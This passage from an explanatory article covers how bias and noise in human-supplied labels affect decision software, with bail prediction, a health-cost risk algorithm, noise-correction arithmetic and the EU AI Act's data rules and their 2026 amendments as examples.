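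Monitoring workers' moods also creates problems. Mortágua suggests that future versions could measure pupil size and heart rate, which would give employers intimate information about their staff. If annotators got less work when they were in a bad mood, those who report their own moods would have a reason to lie, and those with depression could lose income. The EU's AI Act also prohibits using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Regular breaks and a limit on consecutive cases would address tiredness without monitoring moods.

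### Learning from outcomes

A system trained on what happened after a decision avoids copying the person who made it. Bail suits this approach because an American judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial is largely predicting what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained software to make that prediction. In one simulation, decisions based on the software's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. They report that such gains are possible while also reducing racial disparities.

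*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that the "crime" measured in the study was mainly defendants' failure to appear in court. A judge may care much more about violence. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges can have aims beyond the predicted outcome, although violent crime also fell in their simulation.

The harder problem is that nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and a judge releases 60, of whom 12 fail to appear. The software learns a risk of 20 percent. If the judge picked the other 40 arbitrarily, 20 percent is probably right for them too. But if she jailed them because of something she saw in court, their risk might be 50 percent, and the risk for all 100 would be (12 + 20) / 100, or 32 percent. The recorded data would be the same in both cases, so the software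 can't use them to tell which risk is correct.

The bail researchers reduced this problem by using differences between judges, who received cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000. The software takes the lenient judge's 900 and jails the 100 it rates riskiest. That leaves 800 people released, the same number as under the strict judge, whose behavior is all on record. If fewer of them offended than of the strict judge's 800, the software made better choices than the strict judge.

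This comparison can test choices about whom else to jail, but it can't show what would happen if the people whom even lenient judges jail were released. Developers have to fill in those missing outcomes, and *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that all the methods for doing so depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

Triage poses a further difficulty because the decision changes the outcome. If an officer gives a woman with chest pain a bed at once and she recovers, the outcome data may make her look like someone who never needed the bed.

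A complete outcome can also measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined commercial software that health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for illness. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses.

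The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. An accuracy check wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the software predicted costs equally well for both groups. Choosing cost as the label was enough to produce the disparity, even if no doctor's mood or prejudice entered the label directly.

Developers can compare several possible outcomes before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method called AEquity and tests it on the health-cost case, using 1,024 patients, or 3 percent of the data. The researchers used it to compare total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and they conclude that it can identify the less biased outcome from a sample of this size. However, earlier research had already shown which outcome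 was less biased in this case. The method also can't suggest an outcome that nobody recorded, such as pain.

### Asking people why

A recorded decision doesn't show whether the officer moved a patient up the queue because the patient's skin was grey or because the officer had nearly crashed on the drive to work. A short note of the officer's reasons could show this. A developer who reads "grey skin, laboured breathing" learns that the officer used a fact missing from the file. In a school's records, a reason such as "foreign name" reveals a penalty that the school can reject.

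People's reasons are most useful when their choices alone leave a question open. When a participant in a kidney study changes her answer, a researcher could show her both answers, preferably after a rest, and ask which one she stands by. If she says she came to think waiting time mattered, the later answer is the better record of her view. If she can't explain the change, she may have found the choice close.

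But people don't always know why they chose as they did, as the mismatch between some kidney participants' ratings and choices suggests. People can also give a respectable reason for a choice they made on other grounds, as a selector at St George's could have done by citing worries about applicants' English. Having to write a reason may also change the decision, perhaps for the better, but then the records no longer show how officers normally decide.

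The wording of the question also matters. *Judging facts, judging norms* warns against training software to judge rule-breaking from labels that only record facts. Someone who reports that a dog looks aggressive hasn't necessarily judged that its owner broke a rule against aggressive dogs. The researchers found more violations when they inferred them from factual labels than when they asked people directly whether the rule was broken. A hospital that wants to learn who should get the bed therefore needs to ask who should get it, not just who looks most ill.

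### Correcting for noise during training

Noise-robust training assumes that some labels are wrong and tries to allow for it. In the simplest version, the developer knows how often labels flip at random. Suppose repeated files show that the loan reviewer records the opposite of her usual decision 14 percent of the time. Her recorded approval rate is then 0.86 times her usual rate plus 0.14 times the rest, so:

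usual rate = (recorded rate − 0.14) / (1 − 2 × 0.14)

If her recorded decisions show approval rates of 60 percent for group A and 50 percent for group B, the correction changes them to 64 and 50 percent, widening the gap from 10 points to 14. The calculation is right, because random slips had narrowed the gap between her usual decisions about the two groups. But those usual decisions include her bias, so removing the slips makes the bias more pronounced.

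Other methods estimate each rater's reliability from how often they agree with the rest, and give reliable raters more weight. This works well against someone who clicks at random, but badly if nine selectors mark down foreign names and a tenth doesn't, because the tenth disagrees most often and so gets the least weight.

### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems, which include software for school admissions, hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The article emphasizes systems whose outputs influence later inputs, such as a bank's model that learns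 from the decisions of staff who follow its advice.

Providers must also state what they assume the data measure, such as that health costs represent illness. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act largely leaves such requirements for self-driving cars to separate vehicle legislation.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended Article 10 but kept the duty to examine data for bias. It moved the rules on using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for bias checks into a new Article 4a. A provider may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate for the check. It must also restrict access and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Article 4a extends this permission to organisations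 that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not require them to run the checks.

The amendment also delayed the high-risk duties, which were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) describes the Annex III systems as stand-alone and the Annex I systems as embedded in products. The December 2027 date applies to credit scoring of individuals.

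The Act doesn't prescribe a particular test for bias, and Article 10 doesn't mention the mood or tiredness of the people who supply the labels. A bank that compared approval rates by group would find the loan reviewer's 18-point gap. But it could trace 8 of those points to the order of her files only if someone had recorded when she read each one.
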